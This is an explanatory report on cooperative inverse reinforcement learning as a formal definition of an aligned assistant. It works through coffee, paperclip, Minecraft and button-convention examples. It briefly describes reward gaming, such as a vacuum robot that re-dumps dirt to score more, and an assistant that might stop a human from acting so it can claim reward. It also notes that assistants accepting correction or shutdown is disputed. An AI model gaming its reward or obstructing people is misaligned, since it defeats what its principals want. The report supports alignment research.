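# Optimal play in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a definition of an aligned assistant

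## The question and the background it needs

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, is a mathematical model of a person and an AI system working toward a shared goal that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present it as a game for two players, a human and a robot. The robot stands for any AI assistant, with or without a body. Both players receive the same payoff, which depends on the human's preferences, and the robot has to work out those preferences from what the human does. Stuart Russell, one of the model's four inventors, now calls it an assistance game; Dylan Hadfield-Menell uses "CIRL" only for the simplest member of a larger family of such games.

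"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" offers the game as a definition of the value alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue what people want. The game also suggests a definition of an aligned assistant as one that plays optimally, so that no other way of acting, given what it can know, would give the human more reward on average. Whether that definition holds up depends on what the game assumes about the assistant's starting beliefs and about human behaviour. It also depends on whether an assistant that has learned what people want would still let them overrule it, which is disputed.

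### A wrong objective, competently pursued

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the worry behind the game in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. The factory works as programmed, but its owner goes bankrupt on a stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener was thinking of machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that nobody can step in before they finish. With such a machine, he wrote, we need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we actually want and not a "colorful imitation of it". He argued that cooperation between two very different agencies will go badly if they communicate incompletely about their common purpose.

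The usual classroom example comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, they consider scoring a vacuum-cleaning robot by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. The robot can maximize that score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it all back on the floor and cleaning it up again. In a similar footnote in the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), the agent brings in a fresh load of dirt every morning. A better score awards a point for each clean square at each moment. But a robot that does a mediocre job all day can earn the same total as one that cleans furiously between long breaks, and the score doesn't show which one a household would prefer.

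Better engineering does not fix a failure that comes from a badly specified goal. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) distinguishes this from the ordinary kind of failure, in which a system falls short of its goal. For example, a self-driving car with poor vision crashes, and improved vision would help. But a recommendation system that promotes addictive or extremist material because it keeps people clicking is meeting its goal. A more capable version will find more ways to meet the goal its designers wrote down without doing what they intended.

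### Reward, policy, prior and belief

A coffee-making robot, one of Hadfield-Menell's examples, illustrates the four terms used in the rest of this report. Suppose the assistant makes coffee for one person, Ana, who likes either lattes or espressos best.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is. If Ana's favourite drink is worth 1 and the other drink 0, there are two candidate reward functions, and the papers write θ (theta) for the hidden parameter that determines which one is hers. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation, given everything observed so far. "Always make a latte" is a policy, and so is "make whatever Ana chose yesterday". A policy is optimal for a reward function if it earns the most reward on average.

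The assistant does not know θ. It starts with a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns to the possible values before it has observed anything. These might be 60% for latte and 40% for espresso, matching the shares of orders in the neighbourhood. It also needs a *human model*, an assumption about how a person with a given θ would act. Ana is half asleep in the morning, so the assistant assumes that she presses the button for her favourite nine times in ten. One morning she presses espresso. Using Bayes' rule, the assistant multiplies the prior probability of each value by the chance that she would press espresso given that value, then rescales the results to add up to one.

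| Ana's favourite (θ) | Prior | Chance she picks espresso | Product | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latte | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Espresso | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.86 |

The last column is the assistant's *belief*, or posterior. A second espresso would raise it from 86% to 98%, while a latte on the second morning would return it to exactly 40%. Ana supplied only the choices. The assistant had the 60% and the nine in ten before she chose anything, and both affect what it infers from her choices.

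### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The coffee calculation is a small example of *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning and planning start with a reward function and look for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), posed the reverse problem of recovering the reward function from optimal behaviour.

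Stated like that, the problem has too many answers. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits anything a person might do. Hadfield-Menell makes the more general point that with unlimited observations one could learn how an environment works, but not what the person in it wants, unless one also assumes some relation between goals and behaviour. The human model supplies that relation.

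A common model makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is the reward the person can expect after taking the action, and β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. For any β above zero, she errs less often when more is at stake. Ana's nine in ten corresponds to a β of about 2.2.

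A robot could watch people, infer their reward function and then maximize it, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in this plan. One is that the robot would adopt the human's wants as its own. Hadfield-Menell told Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast that a robot which naively optimized what it had inferred from someone's morning routine would wash its own face and then try to drink the coffee. A useful robot would make the coffee while the person is washing. The fix, which he called a minor tweak, is to give the robot the fixed objective of maximizing reward *for the human* and let it get better at this as it learns the human's reward function.

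The other, deeper flaw is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching, and efficient behaviour is a poor way to teach. Someone who makes a quick cup of coffee does not show where the backup supplies are or what happens to a pot left too long on the heating plate. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain such things, and a helpful robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol is for. IRL allows neither, because the person only performs the task and the robot only observes.

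The 2016 paper supports this criticism with a simulation. A demonstrator steers a robot around a grid whose cells carry different rewards. The robot infers the rewards by IRL, then acts alone from a random starting point. An efficient demonstrator goes straight to the most rewarding spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. An instructive demonstrator gives up some reward to visit the other good area as well. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the instructive demonstrations gave the robot a better estimate of the rewards, and it lost less reward when it acted on that estimate. Both demonstrators were programs, and the instructive one knew how the robot would interpret its path. The result is therefore evidence of how much teaching can help under good conditions, but the simulation did not test how real people teach.

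### Russell's three principles

Russell makes a more general proposal based on the same concerns. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that AI took a definition of intelligence that suits people, acting to achieve one's own objectives, and applied it to machines, which have no objectives of their own. Engineers then have to specify the objectives correctly. He calls this the standard model and thinks it unworkable outside the laboratory. He also restates the three principles from his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that are meant to replace it.

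The first of Stuart Russell's three principles for beneficial machines is that "the machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." In an earlier version for Scientific American, he added that the machine has no purpose of its own and no innate desire to protect itself. He told 80,000 Hours that Isaac Asimov's fictional law ordering a robot to preserve its own existence is therefore unnecessary, since a machine that exists only to serve people already has reason to stay in working order whenever that serves them.

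Russell's second principle is the unusual one: "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." He points out that AI researchers stopped assuming in the 1980s that the state of the world was known, but kept assuming that the objective was known. They did this even in work on problems such as recommending medical treatment, where nobody knows at the outset what the patient, the relatives and the insurer each want.

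The third principle connects the other two: "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour." Without such a source, as Russell notes, the machine's uncertainty about the objective would not change what it should do. Suppose the coffee assistant, on its first morning, will never learn anything more. A latte then has an expected reward of 0.6 and an espresso 0.4, and the assistant will act exactly as it would if it were certain of those rewards. Now suppose Ana presses a button before it starts. She picks her favourite nine times in ten, so waiting for her and making what she asks for has an expected reward of 0.9, and the assistant does better to wait.

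Russell presents the assistance game as the precise form of these principles. He also claims that a machine of this kind will accept correction and let people switch it off, a property known as corrigibility, but that claim needs a separate argument.

### Standard, specification, training method

A formal account of alignment could serve as a standard for judging any assistant, regardless of who built it or how. It could also serve as a specification of what a designer should build, or as a training method that produces a working system. An account may do one of these jobs well and another badly.

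Wiener similarly distinguished the definition of perfect play in a game from the methods a player can use. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory defines perfect play, and a ticktacktoe player can achieve it by working through all the possibilities. This is not feasible in checkers. The machines that could beat their own programmers at checkers in 1960 instead used numerical weights for factors such as pieces won and lost, and adjusted those weights by reviewing past games.

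Writers on assistance games have discussed them as a specification, an analytical tool and a training method. In BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, Russell describes a specification, a formal problem for machines to solve with the guarantee that a machine which solves it will benefit us. *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, also presents a specification, since it treats the three principles as guidance for researchers and not as laws to hard-code. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool for working out how well a person and a robot do together when each plays a given strategy. On training, he thought that building current AI systems as solutions to assistance games would not meaningfully reduce the danger from very advanced ones, because today's techniques for tracking uncertainty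 about objectives are not good enough.

That last judgement, from around the time he finished his thesis in 2021, is a criticism of a method, not of the standard. Whether "the assistant plays optimally" can define an aligned assistant is a question about the standard, so it wouldn't matter much here if optimal play took too much computation. A counterexample to the definition would be an assistant that meets it but that we would refuse to call aligned, or one that fails it but that we would call aligned.

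Two distinctions in Russell and Norvig's chapter clarify what such a standard covers. The first is between an agent's behaviour, described as a function from everything it has perceived to what it does, and the program that produces that behaviour. Optimality is a property of the behaviour, so if two assistants would act alike in every situation, either both are optimal or neither is, even if their programs differ. The second distinction is between rationality and perfection. A rational agent maximizes *expected* performance, so a man who crosses an empty street and is killed by a cargo door falling from an airliner was not irrational to cross. Likewise, the coffee assistant that makes a latte on its first morning, with no button to wait for, has done nothing wrong by this standard if Ana turns out to hate milk.

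"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, proposes "a formal definition of the value alignment problem". Such a definition specifies who the players are, what each of them knows and what counts as doing well. Defining an aligned assistant as one that plays optimally is a further step, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are wary of relying much on optimal play. They write that optimal pairs of policies "are only part of the story", because the calculation behind them treats the human as programmable, like the robot. Wiener had a similar doubt about checkers, where he saw no reason to suppose that play worked out against a perfect opponent would be the best play against an ordinary one. In the game, optimality belongs to a pair of policies, but a definition of an aligned assistant has to apply to the assistant alone, and its human partner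 may well not follow the matching policy.

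## The assistance game and its optimal solution

### The definition

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a game with eight components, played by a human and an assistant. The coffee assistant from the previous section can illustrate each component.

| Ingredient | What it is | In the coffee example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world, which both players can see | What is on the counter and in the cup |
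| Aᴴ | The human's possible actions | Press latte, press espresso, do nothing |
| Aᴿ | The assistant's possible actions | Make a latte, make an espresso, wait |
| T | Transitions: the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The machine usually works and sometimes jams |
| Θ | The possible values of θ | Latte or espresso |
| R | The shared reward for each combination of state, two actions and θ | 1 for Ana's favourite, 0 for the other drink |
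| P₀ | The prior over the starting state and θ | 60% latte, 40% espresso |
| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1 | How much tomorrow's coffee counts against today's |

Play begins when chance draws a starting state and a θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀. At each step, both look at the current state and choose their actions at the same time. They then receive the same reward and see each other's actions, and T determines the next state. θ stays the same for the whole game.

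The assistant does not observe the reward it receives, which only measures how well it did. In the formal definition, the assistant's policy maps the history of states and actions to its next action, and that history does not include rewards. If it did, the coffee assistant could make one latte and learn θ with certainty from the reward. The human's policy maps the same history, together with θ, to her next action.

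A pair of policies, one for each player, has a value, which is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

The optimal policy pair is the one with the highest value, which is an expectation over random transitions and over θ, weighted by P₀. An optimal pair can therefore serve a person with unusual tastes badly if the prior gives such people little weight. The calculation also assumes that the two players can coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, which is a strong assumption because the human may not follow her policy.

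Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, because the human gets more of what she wants if the assistant knows what that is. The definition of the game does not itself require either behavior.

### Why the assistant only has to remember its belief

Finding the best pair of policies means coordinating two players who know different things. Problems of this kind are called decentralized partially observable Markov decision processes (Dec-POMDPs), and the running time of general algorithms for them grows doubly exponentially. The first theorem in the 2016 paper reduces the assistance game to an easier problem, a POMDP, which has one decision-maker who cannot see the whole state.

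The decision-maker here is an imaginary coordinator that sees everything both players can see, but not θ. At each step it gives the assistant an action, and it gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ, such as "press latte if you like lattes best, and espresso otherwise". The human applies the rule to her own θ, so the coordinator never needs to know it. Any pair of policies the players could follow corresponds to a coordinator plan that earns the same reward, so the best plan gives the players their best pair of policies.

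The reduction works because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. In a general Dec-POMDP, each player has a private history of observations, and the coordinator would have to track every history the players might have had. In an assistance game, the coordinator's problem has only |S| × |Θ| states, so 100 world states and ten possible values of θ give 1,000 states.

In a POMDP, the decision-maker's probabilities over the hidden part of the state summarize everything in the past that bears on the future. Here the hidden part is θ, so some optimal policy pair depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ. For example, if Ana chooses an espresso on the first morning and a latte on the second, the assistant's belief returns to 40% for espresso. If nothing else has changed, the assistant can then act as it would have with no observations.

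The human's policy also depends on that belief, because what she should do to be understood depends on what the assistant already thinks. She can work out the belief, since she knows the prior and sees the same actions. But the update depends on her entire policy as well as the actions, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) stress in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. An espresso order is evidence about θ only in comparison with what she would have ordered if her favourite had been something else.

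### When no more evidence will come

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model apprenticeship as a game with two phases. In the learning phase, the human and the assistant take turns. In the deployment phase, the assistant acts alone and learns nothing more about θ. Their second theorem is that the optimal assistant in deployment maximizes the reward given by the mean of its belief about θ.

The proof uses the fact that when no action can change the assistant's belief about θ, a plan's value is its average reward over the possible values of θ, weighted by that belief. When the reward is linear in θ, as in the paper's example below, this average equals the reward at the average θ. So if the evidence leaves θ equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1/3, the assistant acts in deployment as if it were certain that θ is 1/6. When θ is only a label, like "latte", one averages the reward functions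 instead.

Acting on an average can also mean choosing something that no possible human ranks first. Suppose θ measures how much a human prefers paperclips to staples, and the assistant can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If it thinks the human is equally likely to care only about paperclips or only about staples, making 90 of either has an expected reward of 45, while making 50 of each gives a reward of 50 in both cases. The assistant will therefore make 50 of each, although either human would have preferred 90 of the item she cares about.

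### Paperclips and staples

That assistant comes from the worked example in the 2016 paper, which is small enough to solve by hand. The human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The prior over θ is uniform. The human moves first, and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The assistant watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

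A human who demonstrates as if nobody were watching chooses among two staples, worth 2(1 − θ) to her, two paperclips, worth 2θ, and one of each, worth θ + (1 − θ) = 1. She makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. She would make one of each only at exactly 0.5, where all three options tie. An assistant that sees two staples concludes that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, for an expected reward of 67.5.

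This serves her well if θ is 0.1 but less well if it is 0.49, when she is almost indifferent between the two products. She would then get 50 from a mixed batch but only 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 from the staples. The assistant can't tell the two cases apart because she does the same thing in both.

Now suppose that she takes the assistant's response into account. If she makes one of each, the assistant infers that θ is near the middle and makes 50 of each, so the total is 1 + 50 = 51. If she makes two staples, the total is 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ). She should switch from staples to one of each at the point where these are equal:

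92(1 − θ) = 51, so 1 − θ = 51/92 and θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

The same argument for paperclips gives 92θ = 51, or θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554. The optimal pair is therefore as follows.

| θ | Human makes | Assistant makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 41/92 | 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 41/92 to 51/92 | 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Above 51/92 | 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

The assistant has no reason to deviate either. If the human makes one of each, the assistant's belief is uniform between the two thresholds, with a mean of 0.5, so a mixed batch has an expected value of 50 and a single-product batch 45. If the human makes two staples, the mean is about 0.22, and 90 staples have an expected value of about 70.

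At θ = 0.49, the human's own output is worth 1 to her if she makes one of each and 1.02 if she makes two staples. But making one of each leads the assistant to produce output worth 50 instead of 45.9, so the total rises by about 4, from 46.92 to 51.

Most values of θ lie outside the middle band, so the average gain is much smaller. Averaged over the uniform prior, the optimal pair earns about 69.27, while the isolated demonstrator and her assistant earn 69. If the assistant learned nothing from the human, it would make 50 of each every time, and the average total would be 51.5. If it could see θ directly, the average would be about 69.28. Ordinary behaviour therefore conveys most of what the assistant needs, and a little deliberate teaching recovers nearly all the rest, because the human can send three signals and the assistant has only three actions.

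Only the human's strategy differs between the two versions of the game. In both, the assistant answers staples with staples, paperclips with paperclips and a mixture with a mixture. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove their third theorem, that there are games in which an expert demonstration is not the human's best response to an assistant that expects one. They infer that designers of such systems should expect experienced users to violate this assumption, because doing so gets them better results.

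### Teaching on a grid

A navigation simulation in the same paper tests the same point in a setting with too many options to list by hand. Instructive demonstrations taught a robot more than efficient ones did. The reward at each cell is a weighted sum of either three or ten features, and θ is the list of weights.

Finding the human's exact best response would take too much computation, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it. Their instructive demonstrator first calculates how much of each feature the robot would expect to see, on average, from someone with the true θ. It then looks for a single path that earns a good reward and roughly matches those amounts. The robot uses maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that assumes a noisily rational human.

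The instructive demonstrator's advantage was statistically significant (p < 0.0001) on regret and on two measures that compare the robot's estimate of θ with the true θ more directly. Regret is the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ. On the two direct measures, the advantage was larger with three features than with ten, which the paper interprets as a sign that three are easier to teach.

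A follow-up experiment varied λ, which sets how close to optimal the robot expects the human to be. At λ = 0, the robot treats her path as random and learns nothing from it. At very high values, it expects the single best path, but many reward functions share the same best path, so the robot can't tell from her path which one is hers. Regret was lowest at intermediate values, so the robot learns most when it allows for some human error, even if she plans her demonstration around the robot.

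### What an optimal assistant does

In these examples, the assistant learns first and then acts. Many systems that learn from human feedback also work this way, building a model of the reward from feedback and then maximizing that reward. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire et al., 2020) calls this approach reward learning and compares it with an assistance game. In an assistance game, learning and acting overlap under a single policy, so the assistant can weigh what an action would teach it against what else the action would achieve.

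The running example is an assistant that has to bake a pie for someone who is busy elsewhere, without knowing which filling she wants. Every filling needs the same dough, so the optimal assistant makes the dough now and waits to choose the filling until she is free to answer a question. A system that had to finish learning before acting would do nothing until she was free, and one that had already finished learning would have to guess the filling. The optimal assistant does better because it plans for information it doesn't have yet.

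The assistant also asks only questions whose answers could affect what it does. In another kitchen, some of the apples may contain worms, and the assistant doesn't know what the person would like done with a bad one. It waits to ask until it finds one, because before then the answer wouldn't change what it does and the question would take up her time.

In the coffee example, suppose that Ana would answer a question truthfully and that being asked lowers her reward by 0.05. On the first morning, with no button to wait for, making a latte has an expected reward of 0.6. An answer would raise this to 1, a gain of 0.4, so the assistant should ask. After one espresso, it is 86% sure that she prefers espresso, and it should still ask because asking gains 0.14. After a second espresso, it is 98% sure. Asking would now gain only 0.02, less than the 0.05 she would lose, so the assistant should just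 make an espresso. If the kitchen runs out of milk, it should never ask, however unsure it is, because it can only make an espresso.

The calculation includes no separate instruction to ask questions, and whether the assistant asks depends entirely on the numbers. If a question lowered Ana's reward by 0.2, the optimal assistant would stop asking after the first espresso. If her reward function left out the nuisance of being asked, the assistant would keep asking as long as it had any doubt. Whether an optimal assistant is also considerate depends on whether the reward function includes what consideration requires.

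Sometimes the assistant can neither ask nor observe and can only wait. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) models this case as a *delayed specification* assistance game, in which the assistant learns nothing more about the true reward function until it is revealed at some later time. The best policy in the meantime trades off expected reward against the ability to do well under a range of reward functions that might be the true one. Making the dough, for example, earns some reward and leaves every filling possible. Filling the pie at once is optimal only if the assistant is confident enough in its guess to make up for the lost options.

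Similar behaviour can emerge through training, without anyone solving the game exactly. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2020), Woodward, Finn and Hausman trained an assistant together with a simulated partner who knew the task. The two learned to share information, seek it and answer each other's questions.

### What it costs to solve the game

Reducing the game to a POMDP makes it easier to solve, but it is still hard because the coordinator has to choose a rule at every step that gives the human's action for each possible θ, and the number of such rules grows exponentially with the number of possible θs. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a cooking task. The human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup and can't say which. At each step each player prepares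 one unit of bread, meat or tomato, or does nothing. With four actions and two recipes, there are 4² = 16 rules for the human and 4 actions for the assistant, so the coordinator has 64 options at every step. With ten recipes it would have more than four million.

Malik and colleagues avoid listing the rules. The usual method for a POMDP plans backwards from the end of the game, using a formula called the Bellman update to calculate what each plan is worth. Each plan for the assistant already includes a response to every action the human might take. Since the human knows the state and θ, the method can calculate directly which action is best for her under each θ, and it doesn't need to consider any other rules. In the cooking task, the planner then has four options to consider at each step, however many recipes there are. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal,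 and report speed-ups of several orders of magnitude for exact solvers.

The same change removes the need to assume that the human plays perfectly. The method needs only the probability that she takes each action, given the value of each action under the assistant's plan, so it also works when she is noisily rational. In the larger games that could now be solved, the human still taught the assistant by choosing actions that were worse in themselves but clearer as signals. The assistant interpreted them as signals and obtained more reward for her.

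Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a class of games in which the human's first informative action reveals θ completely, so the players can solve a long game by looking one step ahead. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two four-block shapes, an L or another shape, starting from two stacked blocks. The person can put the next block on top or at the side if she wants the L, but has to put it at the side if she wants the other shape. A robot that assumes she is building alone treats a side block as ambiguous. If its initial belief in the other shape was below one third, that belief stays below one half after a side block, however rational it assumes she is. It then builds the L, and she can't prevent this with her next block. In the optimal solution, she always puts the block on top if she wants the L, so the robot can infer from a side block that she wants the other shape,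 and it builds that shape whatever its initial belief.

No method will work this well for every game. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a repeated version in which the human has a new θ in every round. She acts, the assistant responds, and both receive a reward. Unlike the assistant in the 2016 definition, this one sees the reward after each round. They define *assistance regret* as the gap between what the players earn over many rounds and what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They prove that, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false, no efficient algorithm can guarantee the players more than a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best pair's reward, even if the guarantee allows a shortfall that becomes negligible over many rounds.

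The maximum coverage problem, which is to choose a few sets that together cover as many items as possible, can be written as an assistance game. Suppose that a person may have any one of a hundred wishes, that each of the assistant's actions satisfies some of them, and that she can send only five different signals. The assistant can then respond with at most five different actions, so the best pair of policies uses the five actions that together satisfy the most wishes and assigns one signal to each action. In 1998 the computer scientist Uriel Feige proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage. Finding nearly optimal pairs for assistance games is therefore also NP-hard.

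Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that reach the 63%, so the bound is tight. Their algorithms need the sequence of wishes to be fixed in advance. If an adversary could choose each wish after seeing the players' past behavior, in some games no learning algorithm would do well.

The hardness result is about the worst case, and many particular games, like the one with the paperclips, are easy. The difficult part is choosing a good code for both players at once. Once the human's signal for each wish is fixed, finding the assistant's best answer in a single round takes little computation. If alignment is defined as optimal play, one can still compare two assistants by having each play the game and seeing which earns more, but in general there is no efficient way to find out how far the better one falls short of the best possible.

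### A game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Researchers who want a working assistant therefore use approximations. Until recently they tested these on games with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger game in Minecraft, a block-building video game. The human sees the blueprint of a house but the assistant does not, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints. Both can place and break blocks in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Each correct block adds 1 to their shared reward and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

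Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of the human and looked for the assistant's best response to it. Shah and colleagues had shown that this is an ordinary POMDP, because a human with a fixed policy is in effect part of the environment. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant trained with PPO could build a house when it knew the blueprint, but it learned to build almost nothing when it did not. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned from the rewards mainly to leave blocks alone.

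One attempted fix rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. This helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant trained this way no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous. It might gain by stopping the human from placing blocks so that it could place them itself. The shared reward removes that incentive because a correct block earns the same reward whoever places it.

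The AssistanceZero algorithm extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by searching through possible continuations. AlphaZero must be given the rules and the scoring, but an assistant isn't told what the human will do next or what she wants. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both from the history of play, then chooses its actions by searching with those predictions.

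To model the fixed human, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses, trained a model to imitate them, and combined it with search so that it built about as well as they did. Working alone, this simulated human finished 90% of a house with 245 block actions. Working with the AssistanceZero assistant, it took 179 actions, and the two finished 93%. The assistant built about a quarter of the house. A comparison assistant, trained to imitate an expert human helper, saved the human four actions and built 3% of the house.

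Human participants who built the same house under several conditions needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would break the rest.

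These results show that approximate play in a large assistance game can produce a useful assistant, but not that the assistant is optimal, because the best possible score is unknown. The training target is also narrower than the optimal pair of policies in the 2016 paper. Laidlaw and colleagues' simulated human keeps the same policy throughout, so the assistant learns to understand her better, but she never changes how she builds to help it do so.

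## Which policy counts as playing optimally

"The assistant plays optimally" has at least four meanings. It could mean that the assistant plays its half of the best pair of policies, or that it gives the best response to a particular human's policy. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their Minecraft assistant to give the best response to one simulated builder, which need not be its half of the best pair. The meanings differ in whose behaviour and whose probabilities go into the calculation, and in whether doing well in expectation is enough.

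### Four readings

J(πᴴ, πᴿ; P) is the expected reward of a pair of policies when θ has distribution P. The human's actual policy is h, and the assistant's model of it is ĥ. P₀ is the prior that both players share in the formal game, P* is the correct prior, Pᴿ is the assistant's actual prior, and θ* is the human's true θ.

| Reading | The assistant's policy πᴿ is optimal if | What this depends on outside the assistant |
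|---|---|---|
| Pair | there is a human policy πᴴ such that no other pair has a higher J(πᴴ, πᴿ; P₀) | The game and its shared prior |
| Actual-human | it maximizes J(h, πᴿ; P*) | What the human really does, and how common each θ really is |
| Own-beliefs | it maximizes J(ĥ, πᴿ; Pᴿ) | Nothing |
| True-θ | it maximizes the reward she can expect when θ is fixed at θ* | What the human really does and really wants |

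Each person has only one θ, so a prior over θ can be "correct" only relative to a group she belongs to. If 60% of the customers in Ana's neighbourhood like lattes best, the correct prior probability that a new customer from there likes them best is 60%.

The pair, actual-human and own-beliefs readings give the same policy if the game has a single optimal pair, the human follows her half of it, and the assistant has the correct prior and an accurate human model. Any best response to her half earns as much as the optimal pair does, and since there is only one such pair, the response must be its other half. If any of these conditions fails, the readings can give different policies.

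Researchers who build assistants mostly aim at the own-beliefs reading, because it is the only one they can compute without knowing the human. The Minecraft assistant, for example, is optimal in the actual-human sense only to the extent that real builders behave like the simulated one. To see how much the choice of model mattered, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of eight human models and tested it with the other seven. Most of the assistants still reduced the builder's work.

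### Conventions that do not mix

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes a person who can press a blue or a red button and a robot that can pick up a blue or a red object. The obvious convention is that pressing a button means wanting the object of the same color. The opposite convention works just as well if both players use it. If the person expects the robot to pick up the red object when she presses blue, she will press blue when she wants red, and the robot will be right to pick up the red object.

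Suppose the object the person wants is worth 1 and the other 0, and she is equally likely to want either. If she and the robot use the same convention, they earn 1 every time, so the game has two optimal pairs. If she uses the obvious convention and the robot uses the crossed one, they earn 0 every time, while a robot that ignored the buttons would earn 0.5 on average. Yet the crossed robot is optimal under the pair reading, because its policy belongs to an optimal pair. It is also optimal under the own-beliefs reading if it expects people to use the crossed convention. It fails only under the actual-human and true-θ readings.

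Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They write that computing an optimal pair is "not the same as 'solving' a CIRL game", because the calculation assumes coordination, while a real assistant has to deal with coordination problems and uncertainty about what the other player will do. In a footnote they leave games with several optimal pairs to future work, and in their conclusion they call it "clearly infeasible" to program both players to follow a set plan. They instead want research on how two independent players arrive at policies that are best responses to each other.

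Two policies can be best responses to each other without being the best pair, as the paperclip game shows. Suppose the assistant responds to two paperclips by making 90 staples and to two staples by making 90 paperclips. A human who knows this and wants staples will make two paperclips, for a total of 2θ + 90(1 − θ). She does so whenever θ is below 39/88 (about 0.443), and makes one of each when θ is near the middle. Each policy is a best response to the other, but their average total is about 68.3, compared with 69.27 for the optimal pair.

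The loss is small because the human makes so little herself, but the case shows a weakness in the actual-human reading. That reading takes her behaviour as given, although here she behaves awkwardly only because the assistant does. An assistant that has pushed someone into a poor convention can still be the best response to how she now behaves, so it would count as playing optimally.

People usually settle such cases by picking whichever convention stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Fisac and colleagues expect that robots will need to take this into account. None of the formal game's eight components distinguishes blue-for-blue from blue-for-red, so an assistant has to learn from people which one they find obvious.

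Players can also learn to coordinate through repeated play. In the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human and the assistant start without a common language. The human's algorithm works out a good joint plan from the wishes she has had so far and plays her half of it, while the assistant learns from the rewards which responses work. The proof requires that she rarely change plans and that the assistant adapt quickly when she does.

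Without prior agreement, the players' shortfall against the guaranteed 63% of the best pair's reward grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. If they start with a shared map from sequences of human actions to assistant policies, it grows at most in proportion to √T. After 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, these bounds are 1,000 and 100. Both assume that the assistant sees the reward and the human follows the algorithm, so they are a guide to the reward lost in coordinating, not a forecast for real users.

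### A good bet that fails, and two different priors

If Ana wanted an espresso, the coffee assistant's latte on the first morning was a good bet that failed. It was still optimal under every reading except the true-θ one, under which the assistant should have made an espresso. No assistant can reliably meet that standard with what it knows. Laidlaw and colleagues encountered the same problem in Minecraft, where a block that is a good bet given everything the assistant has seen will sometimes be wrong and lose a point.

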